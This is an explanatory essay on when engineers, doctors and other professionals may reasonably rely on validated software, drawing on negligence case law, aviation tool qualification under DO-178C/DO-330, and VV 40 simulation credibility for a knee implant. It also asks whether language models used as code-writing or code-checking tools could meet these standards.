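# When professionals may rely on validated software, and whether AI models could qualify

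## Duty of care, and what it means to validate software

Engineers, doctors, accountants and lawyers leave much of their calculating and sorting to software. They seldom wrote the programs, and few of them could judge the source code even if the vendor (the company that makes or licenses the software) showed it to them. They still rely on the output, meaning that they act on it without redoing the work by other means, and much professional work would stop if they didn't. Sometimes the output is wrong and somebody is harmed, and a court then has to decide whether the professional relied on it reasonably or carelessly. Lawyers approach that question through the law of negligence, which concerns what a person did, while engineers and regulators approach it through verification and validation, which provide evidence about what a program does. The two fields developed separately, and people often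 assume that an answer in one is also an answer in the other.

Suppose a structural engineer has to approve a short timber beam. The beam spans 1.5 metres, rests on a support at each end, and carries a machine of about four tonnes at its middle. The machine's maker allows 1.5 millimetres of sag. The engineer types the dimensions into a program her firm has licensed for years, gets a sag of 1.04 millimetres, and signs the drawing without doing any other calculation. What would have to be true for her to have taken proper care?

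Professionals are not at fault merely for using software. Dal Pino (2014) wrote in *Do You Know the Standard of Care?*, a white paper for the structural engineers' trade council, that computer analysis of structures was the norm in their profession, though it had not been a generation earlier. But engineers remain responsible for the work they delegate to a program. Laurie and Becker (2004) warned in *Responsible Use of Computer Technology by Engineers* that engineers are "prime targets" when someone seeks to recover losses from a computer failure on a building project.

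### The four parts of negligence

Suppose the beam sags more than the program predicted and the machine is ruined. If the owner sues for negligence, the owner must prove that the engineer owed them a duty of care, that she breached it, that they suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm those one serves. The engineer breaches it by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care against which a court judges a professional's conduct, usually that of a reasonably competent member of the profession.

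Duty and harm are easy to establish in this case, because the owner hired her and the machine is scrap. The dispute will be over breach and, less obviously, causation.

A wrong result does not by itself prove that an engineer breached her duty of care. In *Gagne v. Bertran*, a California case that Dal Pino quotes, the court held that people who hire experts can expect reasonable care and competence but not infallibility: "They purchase service, not insurance." Under strict liability, by contrast, the person who caused the loss pays for it whether or not she did anything wrong. Courts apply strict liability to makers of defective products, and it can reach an engineer who helps to create one, but they rarely apply it to engineering services. The vendor of the beam program may have to bear part of the loss, under rules that are still unsettled for software. The engineer is still responsible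 for her own conduct, which the court will compare with what a competent engineer would have done before signing.

### Custom and reasonable care

A judge or juror who has never designed a beam can find out what reasonable care requires by asking other engineers what they do. Dal Pino defends this method with an argument from the law professor Richard Epstein. A court could in principle work out for itself which precautions were worth their cost, but it would first have to become expert in engineering. Engineers and their clients have already weighed precautions against their cost over thousands of projects, so the profession's custom is a fair guide to what is reasonable, and expert witnesses can describe it.

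The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that customs track costs and risks. Some customs survive out of habit, and a profession can get used to a program as easily as to anything else. Custom may also set a low standard. Peck and Hoch (1985), in *Liability of Engineers for Structural Design Errors*, complained that the law protected structural engineers who designed at the minimum professional level of competence, even where the state of the art had moved well past it.

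American judges have had a precedent on lagging customs since 1932, when the Second Circuit decided *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The owners of the cargo and the barges sued, and the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion on appeal. According to its passage on the radios, which Whitney reprints in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for students, weather reports broadcast from Arlington had predicted strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs' crews had their own radio sets, but the sets were out of order, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised them. A good set cost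 little and was reliable if maintained.

Hand did not excuse the owner, although only one line in the trade equipped its tugs with radios. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. On causation, he found that the tugs would have received the reports with proper sets, and that the loss followed directly from not having them.

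People sometimes overread the case. Hand went on to say that there was no real custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so he did not need the sentence about a whole calling to decide the appeal. Dal Pino makes a different mistake when he treats the case as a gradual return to strict liability. Hand still asked what a prudent owner would have done, and the owner lost because a cheap and dependable precaution was available.

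For most of the twentieth century, doctors, unlike tug owners, could defend themselves against a negligence claim by showing that they had followed accepted practice. The test in English law comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. McNair framed his direction around any work that needs special skill, and English courts have applied it to other professions. By the time the law-journal comment *The Bolam Test Lives On* appeared in 1998, critics had been attacking the test for years, largely because it seemed to let doctors set the standard by which they were judged.

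The House of Lords loosened it slightly in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in hospital with croup, had two episodes of serious breathing trouble. The doctor whom the nurse called neither came nor made sure that anyone else did, and the defence admitted that this was a breach, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The boy then collapsed and suffered severe brain damage. The remaining dispute was over causation. The doctor testified that she would not have put a breathing tube into him even if she had come, so the family had to show that no competent doctor could have made that choice, and the experts disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a defendant can be liable despite supporting expert opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible", in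 a passage that isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* reproduces for surveyors. He expected this to be rare, and he found the defence experts' opinion in this case logical. The defence won at every level, as Timms' *Clinical Negligence* notes.

The test still governs, and the UK Supreme Court applied it in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not told a patient about anti-inflammatory drugs because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of the heart inflammation they treat. He died the day after leaving hospital. The court held that she was not negligent, because a responsible body of doctors shared her view, even if another responsible body thought the drugs a reasonable option. An English engineer choosing between two well-regarded programs, or two accepted ways of checking one, would presumably have the same latitude.

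American doctors are losing some of their power to set their own standard of care. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two traditional reasons for this power: lay jurors cannot judge medicine, and doctors can be trusted to put patients before profit. Peters finds neither convincing. His worst example is the radical mastectomy. Surgeons performed it on thousands of women, and met the standard of care by following custom, while confident cancer specialists delayed for decades the trials that would have shown the operation to be worthless.

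In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose "restatements" of the law American courts often cite, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. A doctor who does what most doctors do can therefore still fail to meet the standard, if doctors themselves would not call that practice competent. Custom still carries considerable weight. Peters, who advised the drafters and favours the change, describes a dispute over how much, which ended with comments to the effect that prevailing practices are "usually" competent. The drafters also did not go as far as *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for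 glaucoma, although the specialty did not routinely test patients under 40 and the risk at that age was one in 25,000. Healthcare Perspectives' *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the drafters' comment that the decision is regarded as anomalous.

It is uncertain how much the restatement changes the law. It binds a court only once that court adopts it. Peters argues that it mostly catches up with existing law, since about forty percent of states were already using the language of reasonable care by 2000. But a medical journal article, abstracted in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), cautions doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice. As of March 2025, Healthcare Perspectives knew of no reported opinion examining the restatement. The US Supreme Court has since cited it, according to The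 ALI Adviser's *Torts*, but in a free-speech case about counselling.

Colleagues who testify that every firm in town uses her program will therefore help the engineer with the beam, but they will help her less if they have to add, under questioning, that a competent engineer knows which beams not to use it for. The radio example shows that a professional can also be careless by not using a good tool. Deepika Srivastava, an executive at a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) that for doctors, not using AI could look negligent, while relying on it too heavily may look careless. Breast screening already raises the practical question of whether a doctor must follow a machine that outperforms her.

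### Specification, verification, validation and context of use

So which beams should the engineer have kept out of the program? That depends on what its makers wrote it to do.

A specification is a written statement of what a program must output for each kind of input, precise enough to identify a wrong output. Suppose the beam program's specification requires it to return PL³/(48EI), correct to one part in a thousand, for a rectangular beam resting on two end supports with a load at its middle. P is the load, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a rectangle, I is the width times the cube of the depth, divided by twelve.

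The engineer's beam is 100 millimetres wide and 300 deep, which makes I equal to 225 million mm⁴. With a load of 40,000 newtons, a span of 1,500 millimetres and a stiffness of 12,000 newtons per square millimetre, the formula gives a deflection of 1.04 millimetres. The program also gave 1.04, so it did what its specification requires.

Verification means showing that a program does what its specification or mathematical model says. For simulations, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching document from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes it as assessing how accurate the numerical solution is relative to the exact solution of the mathematical model. A tester could run the beam program on a million beams, compare each answer with the formula, and find no fault.

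But the formula accounts only for bending. A loaded beam also deforms in shear, as its layers slide slightly past one another. For a rectangular section, this adds a sag of about 0.3PL/(GA), where A is the area of the cross-section and G is the material's stiffness against sliding. Wood slides easily along its grain, so its G is low. With G at 750 newtons per square millimetre, shear adds 0.80 millimetres, so the real beam sags about 1.84 millimetres and the machine is out of tolerance.

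| | Long beam | Short beam |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 6 m | 1.5 m |
| Load at the middle | 10 kN | 40 kN |
| Program's answer (bending only) | 16.7 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Sag with shear counted | 17.5 mm | 1.84 mm |
| Excess over the program's answer | 5% | 77% |

The long beam has the same cross-section and timber, but a smaller ratio of depth to span. An error of 5 percent is harmless there because planks differ from one another by more than that. For this timber, shear increases the bending figure by a fraction equal to about 19 times the square of the depth-to-span ratio, so the error grows quickly as beams get shorter and deeper.

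Comparing the program with its formula doesn't reveal this problem. Somebody has to load real beams and measure them, or use a better theory that others have already tested that way. This is validation, which means showing that a program's results match reality closely enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because a laboratory that tested only six-metre floor joists could truthfully report that the program was validated, but its report would not help the engineer with the short beam.

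The last of the four terms, context of use, covers the exact question a tool is used to answer, the conditions of use, and the part its output plays in the decision. For the engineer, the context is roughly whether a timber beam five times as long as it is deep will sag less than 1.5 millimetres under a fixed load, when no one will check the figure before the machine is placed on the beam. It includes whether anyone will check the figure because that affects how much harm an error can do. ASME asks users to establish, among other things, whether the conditions of the validation tests were close enough to the real system and what would happen if the result were inaccurate.

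ASME points out that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently. For them, verification usually means checking a finished system against its written requirements, and validation means checking that the system meets its users' needs, which may involve no laboratory measurement. Two certificates that both include the phrase "verified and validated" may therefore be based on quite different work.

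### Three questions about one signature

Someone who defends a decision by saying that the software was validated might mean one of three things, and the beam example shows how they differ.

- Was the tool sound? The beam program was. It solved its equation correctly.
- Was it sound for this use? It was not, because its equation leaves out something that matters in short timber beams.
- Did the professional use it and review its output competently? This is still open, and it is the one that bears directly on breach.

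A validation certificate can establish whether a tool was sound only for the version and uses the tester examined, and somebody still has to check whether the case in hand is one of those uses. If the certificate for the beam program reads "timber beams with a span of at least fifteen times the depth", the engineer had the information she needed and did not use it. If it reads only "timber beams", she has a much better defence, though a competent engineer might be expected to know about shear without any certificate. David Simon, a law professor who studies medical liability, made the same point when he told Medical Economics that doctors should be wary of adopting a technology before they have seen how it was validated.

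A certificate cannot show that she used the program competently, because the issuer signed it before she used it. If she had entered a load of 4 kilonewtons instead of 40, a sound program would have returned 0.10 millimetres, and a competent engineer should find that figure suspicious for a four-tonne machine.

Conversely, an engineer can use an uncertified program with proper care if she independently checks its output by a method that does not share the tool's likely errors. The choice of method matters more than the effort. If she had worked the short beam by hand from the same bending formula, she would have got 1.04 millimetres again and signed with more confidence. This makes causation harder to prove. The owner's lawyer may prove that careful engineers always do a hand calculation, but the defence can answer that the usual hand calculation would have changed nothing. The lawyer would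 do better to show that a competent engineer would have compared the span with the depth, which takes a few seconds and would have led her to use the fuller formula.

Section 6 of the malpractice restatement offers one model for how much weight a court might give a good certificate. A doctor who proves that she followed a guideline from an authoritative body has given the jury enough to find in her favour, but the jury does not have to. A patient, however, cannot use a departure from the guideline to establish a violation. The section covers medical guidelines, not software, but the same approach would be sensible for certificates. A certificate would be good evidence of care for someone who stayed within its terms, and the lack of one would prove little against someone who checked the answer another way.

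General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, accept open-ended requests. They are hard to validate because they have no specification of correct output, so testers have nothing exact to verify them against. Users also set a new context of use with almost every request, so evidence from one task may be of little use in judging performance on the next.

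## Aircraft software tools whose output nobody checks

The engineer with the timber beam could have defended her signature with evidence that the program suited short beams or with an independent check of its answer. Companies that write aircraft software have the same choice for the tools they use to generate code, run tests and measure how thorough the tests were. They must either verify each tool's output or put the tool through tool qualification, the formal process by which aviation accepts a tool whose output nobody will check.

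The rule comes from DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. Neither DO-178C nor DO-330 is compulsory. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepts them as one way to meet the airworthiness rules, but a company may propose another way if it is equally safe.

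### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a short paper from a group of the standard's users called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, breaks the decision into steps.

A team first asks whether the tool replaces a required step. A program that only draws charts for progress meetings does not, so it needs no qualification.

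Next the team asks whether anyone checks the tool's output. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run, could easily put an error into an aircraft. Teams still use compilers without qualifying them, because they test the compiled program afterward. Output is harder to check when a tool only looks for errors. Reading its clean report is not enough, because the report leaves out any error the tool missed. The forum therefore counts such output as verified only if somebody also confirms the activity that the tool took over.

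If nobody checks a tool's output, the team has to work out what harm the tool could do. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft software could insert an error. Other tools could only fail to detect one, and for these the team considers how much other work it skips because of the result. The team also considers how critical the aircraft software is, from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level D, whose failure would have minor effects. Together these answers determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, publishes the full table.

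| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool could insert an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

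Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at Levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several checks in a row, each of which may catch what the others miss. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that using a tool under criterion 2 amounts to removing one of those checks.

### A test-coverage tool and a code generator

A test-coverage tool records which parts of a program the team's tests have run. A faulty one may report that the tests ran a line they never ran, but it cannot put a bad line into the program. It therefore falls under criterion 3, so a team that wants to use its reports unchecked has to qualify it at TQL-5, whatever the level of the aircraft software.

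TQL-5 has 14 objectives. The team begins by writing a specification, called the tool operational requirements, of what the project needs the tool to do and in what environment. For example, one requirement might be to "mark a branch as covered only if a test has taken it". The team then installs the tool on the project's own machines and tests it against the requirements, for example on small programs whose covered branches somebody has worked out by hand. It also has to validate the requirements by checking whether they include everything the project will rely on the tool to do.

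Other objectives at this level require the team to identify and archive the exact version of the tool, examine its known bugs, and obtain an independent review of whether the team followed its plans. None of this requires information about how the vendor built the tool. Many vendors sell qualification kits that contain the vendor's share of the evidence, but Rapita Systems advises buyers to check that a kit covers every feature they intend to use, since kits generally leave some out.

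A code generator needs far more. Suppose engineers draw a stall warning's logic as a diagram, and a generator turns the diagram into source code. A fault in the generator could put a wrong comparison into the aircraft's software. If the warning is Level A software and nobody checks the code against the diagram, the generator needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traced what each TQL adds to the one below it.

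| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| TQL-5 | Operational requirements, tests of the installed tool against them, an identified and archived version |
| TQL-4 | Adds requirements for every function of the tool, tests that cover them, written plans, problem reports and change control |
| TQL-3 | Adds a detailed design and source code that follow written standards, and tests that run every statement |
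| TQL-2 | Adds tests that take every decision both ways, and independent work on 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | Adds tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, and independent work on 11 more objectives |

Above TQL-5, the obligation to qualify tools extends to those the vendor used. If one of them could have inserted an error into the generator and nobody verified its output, it must be qualified to the same level as the generator, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

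Pothon compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the aircraft software itself. Once the generator is qualified, the team can skip most of the checks it would otherwise make on the generated source code. It still has to analyse the code's worst-case running time and memory use, and confirm that it gave the generator every input file. Qualification also doesn't show that the diagram is right. If the engineers drew the wrong logic, even a perfect generator will reproduce it in the code, much as the beam program correctly solved an equation that left out shear.

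### One version, one configuration, one project

DO-178C defines tool qualification as a process carried out "within the context of a specific airborne system". A team declares the tool in the certification plan for that system, and the qualification does not automatically cover the next system. Pothon writes that a later project can reuse the earlier evidence if it needs the same qualification level or a lower one and if the version, the requirements and the operating environment are unchanged.

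These limits follow from what the tests can show. A vendor that fixes one fault may introduce another in a feature that passed its tests, and a coverage tool that reads one compiler's output correctly may misread another's. Even if the tool hasn't changed, a new project may depend on a function nobody tested.

Updating a tool takes more work when its qualification level is stricter. EASA says a team should analyse the impact of changes such as a new tool version or a new use of an existing tool. If a team has only upgraded its workstations, it can usually do that analysis without the vendor. For a new version of a TQL-5 coverage tool, it might rerun its own test programs and review the list of known bugs. For a new version of a TQL-1 generator, the vendor has to work out which requirements, design documents, source code and tests each change affects, and verify them again. A project therefore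 has good reason to keep an old version long after the vendor has replaced it.

### The rule for cars

Carmakers use a similar but slightly different method. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers first decide whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate how likely they are to prevent or notice the error. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool gets TCL1 and needs no qualification if it could do neither, or if the rest of the process would very probably catch its errors. It gets TCL2 if engineers have medium confidence that they would catch its errors, and TCL3 if they have less.

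A compiler can therefore go without qualification in a car project, as in an aircraft project, because thorough tests of the compiled program would probably expose its mistakes. For tools rated TCL2 or TCL3, engineers choose among four kinds of evidence: a record of successful use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. The more critical the car's function, the more the standard favours the last two.

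DO-178C treats whether anyone verifies a tool's output as a yes-or-no question, while ISO 26262 uses a scale. The scale suits partial checks better, but it leaves more to the judgement of engineers who want to use the tool. When in doubt, they are supposed to choose the more cautious rating.

### Does the evidence show correct output?

A sceptic could object that satisfying the objectives shows that a company worked in an orderly way, not that its tool gives correct answers. Holloway and Graydon partly support this objection. In their reconstruction of DO-330, a tool's correctness at TQL-5 is inferred from the adequacy of the processes around it. They also studied DO-178C, on which DO-330 is modelled, and repeatedly found objectives that neither the standard nor its supporting papers explained. The committee that wrote DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed,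 but not on why, and had agreed even less on the reasons for assigning them to particular software levels.

The qualification processes include tests of the tool's output, so a coverage tool that marks the wrong branches fails at TQL-5 even if its paperwork is in order. The rest of the process evidence matters because nobody can test a code generator on every possible diagram. A conventional program mostly treats inputs the same way if they take the same path through its code. So if reviewers have read the code and the tests have exercised every branch, success on the tested diagrams is a good reason to expect success on untested ones.

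That reply is convincing for conventional tools, but it leaves two gaps. Satisfying every objective does not establish a tool's error rate, and a tool that meets its requirements is only as useful as those requirements. Regulators narrow the second gap by approving software only as part of a specific product, where they can see what the project is relying on. Holloway and Graydon thought this practice might be wise, because they could not judge in the abstract whether the evidence was adequate.

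### A language model as a development tool

DO-330 has no separate rules for AI, so the same questions apply to a language model that writes or checks code as to any other tool.

A model that drafts Level A code needs no qualification if the team reviews and tests the code exactly as if a colleague had written it. The team must therefore do the whole verification and not just glance at the draft, though how reliably people find a model's mistakes is a separate question. The team would also be unwise to let the same model write the tests, because a model that misread a requirement when writing the code may misread it the same way in the test, and the code will pass. Pothon notes that when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one, a single error must not be able to affect both, and that separate teams or dissimilar methods can prevent this. Using one model for both the code and the tests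 does not provide that separation, even in different sessions.

If nobody checked the Level A code a model wrote, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-1, and the reply to the sceptic fails in that case. The program that runs a language model is short and does much the same arithmetic for every request, so a handful of prompts could execute nearly every statement in it. Those tests would meet the coverage objective but reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to satisfy a requirement.

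A model that only checks code has a better chance of qualifying. If it reviews source code against a coding standard and nobody repeats the review, it could miss errors but not introduce them. It would therefore need qualification at TQL-5, which does not require the team to know how the vendor trained it. The team would have to keep the same model version, prompt and settings, and the qualification would no longer hold if the vendor silently updated the model.

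A harder problem is that the model will sometimes miss a violation. If the requirement is to flag every violation, a model that finds 99 out of 100 does not meet it. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from an industry workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, argues that AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a qualification process that depends on predictability. It also asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors a tool will miss. A team that runs its own copy of a model can often get it to give the same answer to the same input every time, but that does not make its answers to new inputs predictable.

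Defenders of the model could argue that human reviewers miss violations too. DO-178C requires a tool to give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, and a good model might meet that requirement. But none of the 14 objectives at TQL-5 includes a comparison with human reviewers, so someone would have to design one and persuade the certifying authority to accept it. ELISA concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes.

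### What regulators have published on AI

Most of what aviation regulators and standards groups published on AI in 2025 and 2026 is about AI in aircraft and air traffic systems, not AI that helps build them. EASA's first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may run with no human user present. The FAA writes on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation methods.

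The main industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the draft as due on 31 December 2026. For tools, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) mentions a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools.

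EASA (2026) nevertheless wrote, in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is nearly the same as the DO-178C rule. EASA also cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a company that has a person review its model's output still has to show that the reviewer verifies it fully and independently.

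## Evidence required for a simulated knee implant test

Under the aviation rule, a tool either needs qualification or does not. Medical device companies more often have to decide how much evidence a simulation needs. They simulate an implant on a computer, test some real ones in a laboratory, and use both results to judge whether the implant is strong enough. The more they rely on the simulation, the more evidence they need that its results are right.

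ASME wrote a standard for deciding how much evidence a computational model needs, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), which engineers call VV 40. Its drafting subcommittee included staff from device makers, software vendors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the country. According to the subcommittee's early slides, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, other standards already covered how to verify and validate a model, so VV 40 would cover how much of that work a particular use requires.

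ASME (2026) has since published a worked example, technical report VVUQ 40.1, on the tibial tray of an artificial knee. The tray is a metal plate that the surgeon fixes to the top of the shin bone to support the plastic bearing surface. Every step bends the tray slightly, and repeated bending can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it could easily withstand once.

ISO's *Implants for surgery* (2020) describes the physical test. A technician clamps one half of the implant's tray and leaves the other half unsupported. A machine then presses repeatedly on the free half until the tray breaks or completes a set number of cycles. Ten million cycles at ten per second take more than eleven days. A company that sells the tray in eight sizes uses a simulation to find the weakest, so that it can physically test only that one.

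The weakest tray size is hard to guess. If the tray were a plain plate, the highest bending stress would be 6Fd/(wt²), where F is the force, d its distance from the clamp, w the width of the plate and t its thickness. A bigger tray has a larger d and w, so if every size has the same thickness, the two changes nearly cancel. The weakest size then depends on details such as the keel under the tray and the curve of the corner where they meet. Engineers account for these details with finite element analysis, in which a program divides the shape into thousands of small blocks, called elements, and calculates how they deform together.

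### From the question to the risk

A company following VV 40 first states its question of interest, which should be about the device, not the model. In the FDA's 2024 webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan warned against questions as broad as whether a device is safe. For the tray, a suitable question is whether every size will survive the fatigue test.

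The company then states the context of use. Here, engineers simulate the test on all eight sizes to predict the peak stress in each, then send the size with the highest predicted stress to the laboratory. The laboratory's results, not the simulation, show whether that size is strong enough.

Model influence is the weight the simulation carries in answering the question, compared with the other evidence. Medium seems a fair rating here. A physical test follows the simulation, but it would not show whether the engineers had chosen the wrong size to test. If they pick size 5 and size 6 is really weaker, size 5 may pass and size 6 will go on sale untested. The passing result still offers some protection, because size 6 is probably only a little weaker than the tray that survived.

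Decision consequence is the harm that a wrong answer to the question would cause. Pathmanathan stressed that it does not depend on the model, so a company should rate it as if no simulation existed. A tray that breaks inside a patient usually means another operation. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, rated the consequence as medium for the same reason when they applied the standard to titanium plates that hold broken ribs together. Their study is useful here because they published their ratings and measurements in detail.

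Influence and consequence together determine the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Both are medium for the tray, so its model risk is medium.

The company uses the risk to set its credibility goals. VV 40 lists 13 credibility factors, or 23 counting subdivisions, and suggests increasingly demanding levels of work for each. For the number of physical samples, the lowest level is a single sample, the next is several, and the highest is enough for statistical analysis. Engineers choose a level for each factor to match the risk and explain the choice. They then do the work and judge whether the results are adequate for the context of use.

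### The evidence

For code verification, Park and Lee ran the program on a problem with a known exact answer and found a 0.7 percent error in the highest stress. They also reviewed the software's list of known faults, as an aircraft team does for a tool it qualifies.

A correct program can still give a poor answer if the elements are too large or of the wrong type, and a mistake of this kind contributed to the loss of the Sleipner A offshore platform. Engineers check whether the elements are small enough by repeating the calculation with smaller ones until the answer stops changing. Park and Lee tried five sizes, from 1 millimetre to 0.25. Going from 0.3 to 0.25 changed the highest stress by about 0.6 percent, so they used 0.3. The type of element mattered far more. With the simplest four-cornered elements, the simulated plate was up to 17 percent stiffer than the real one. With a more flexible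 version of the same shape, the results were within about 5 percent of the measurements.

The validation step compares the simulation with experiment. Park and Lee bent five real plates between rollers and discarded one that slipped. The simulation overestimated stiffness by 2.2 percent and the force at which the plate began to bend permanently by 2.6 percent. It underestimated the force at 10 millimetres of bending by 4.8 percent. All three errors were within their 5 percent limit.

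That result is less impressive than it looks, because Park and Lee chose the simulation's value for friction between plate and rollers to fit the measurements. They tried six values and kept 0.1, which they judged closest. With 0.2, the predicted force at which the plate began to bend permanently would have been 7 percent too high, and the model would have missed the limit. Choosing an input this way is calibration. Pathmanathan described validation as a test against data independent of those used to build the model, so the bending tests gave only a partly independent check.

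Engineers can glue strain gauges to a real tray and compare the readings with the simulation at the same points. The highest stress often lies in a tight corner where a gauge will not fit, so they may have to compare at nearby points and infer how accurate the simulation is in the corner. If the simulation overstated the stress in every size by 3 percent, the sizes would still rank in the same order, but errors are not always constant. The American standards body ASTM, in *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee Tibial Components* (2019), reports a comparison in which the simulated stress was 3.1 percent above the gauge reading at one point and below it at another. Under the standard, engineers should allow for the difference when they pick the worst size. If the simulation gives 361 megapascals for size 5 and 356 for size 6, the 1.4 percent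 gap is too small to trust, and the company should test both.

Uncertainty analysis deals with the inputs that nobody knows exactly. Park and Lee ran 30 simulations in which they varied the stiffness of the titanium by 1.2 percent either way and the positions of the rollers by 0.2 millimetres. They combined the resulting spread with the scatter in the physical measurements:

u² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

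Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty, u_input the uncertainty from the inputs and u_D the experimental uncertainty. They multiplied u by 1.73 to get a 95 percent band, and checked whether the gap between simulation and experiment fell inside it. The stiffness gap of 1.26 newtons per millimetre was within its band of 1.83, but the gap in force at 10 millimetres was 6.8 newtons, outside its band of 3.0. They attributed the force gap to their simplified description of how titanium behaves once it has bent permanently. They had also set u_num to zero, so their bands were probably too narrow.

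Less precise measurements widen the band and make this check easier to pass, so a gap inside the band does not by itself show that a model is accurate. The check is informative only alongside a limit on the size of the gap.

Applicability concerns how closely the validation tests resemble the actual use. If the engineers put gauges only on size 4, they have to explain why the comparison also supports predictions for sizes 1 and 8. A good explanation might be that all the sizes have the same metal, kind of corner and clamp. A size with a differently shaped keel would weaken that explanation.

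ASTM warns that the load on a tray in the body will generally differ from the load in its fatigue test, which it designed for comparing trays under similar conditions. Even an exact simulation of the test would have the same limitation. VV 40 can help a company show that its simulation matches the test, but the company needs other evidence that the test represents walking, climbing stairs and stumbling.

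Someone has to judge whether the evidence is adequate, because VV 40 has no total score or pass mark. Another engineer could reasonably have been stricter than Park and Lee, who accepted the model even though two of the five outputs they compared fell outside the uncertainty band. They accepted it partly because every error was under 5 percent and partly because the largest error came after permanent bending, which the standard measures of plate strength do not cover.

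### If the simulation replaces the test

Suppose the company now wants to skip the laboratory test and sell the tray based on the simulation alone. The question of interest and the decision consequence stay the same. The context of use changes because the company would no longer have a physical result for any size of this tray, so model influence rises to high.

| | Simulation picks the size to test | Simulation replaces the test |
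|---|---|---|
| What engineers must predict | Which size has the highest peak stress | Whether every size survives all the cycles |
| Other evidence of this tray's strength | Fatigue tests of the chosen size | None |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Useful experiments | Strain measurements on one or more sizes | Strain measurements on several sizes, and fatigue tests of similar trays run until they break |
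| Agreement with experiment that Park and Lee take from the standard | Within 10% | Within 5%, with uncertainty included |

The change is bigger than the move from 10 to 5 percent suggests. The engineers needed only stresses to rank the sizes, but to replace the test they must also predict how many cycles the finished metal will withstand at those stresses. That depends on the surface finish, any porous coating and small flaws from manufacture. A physical test includes these effects because it uses a real tray. ASTM's procedure for simulating trays excludes the prediction of fatigue strength.

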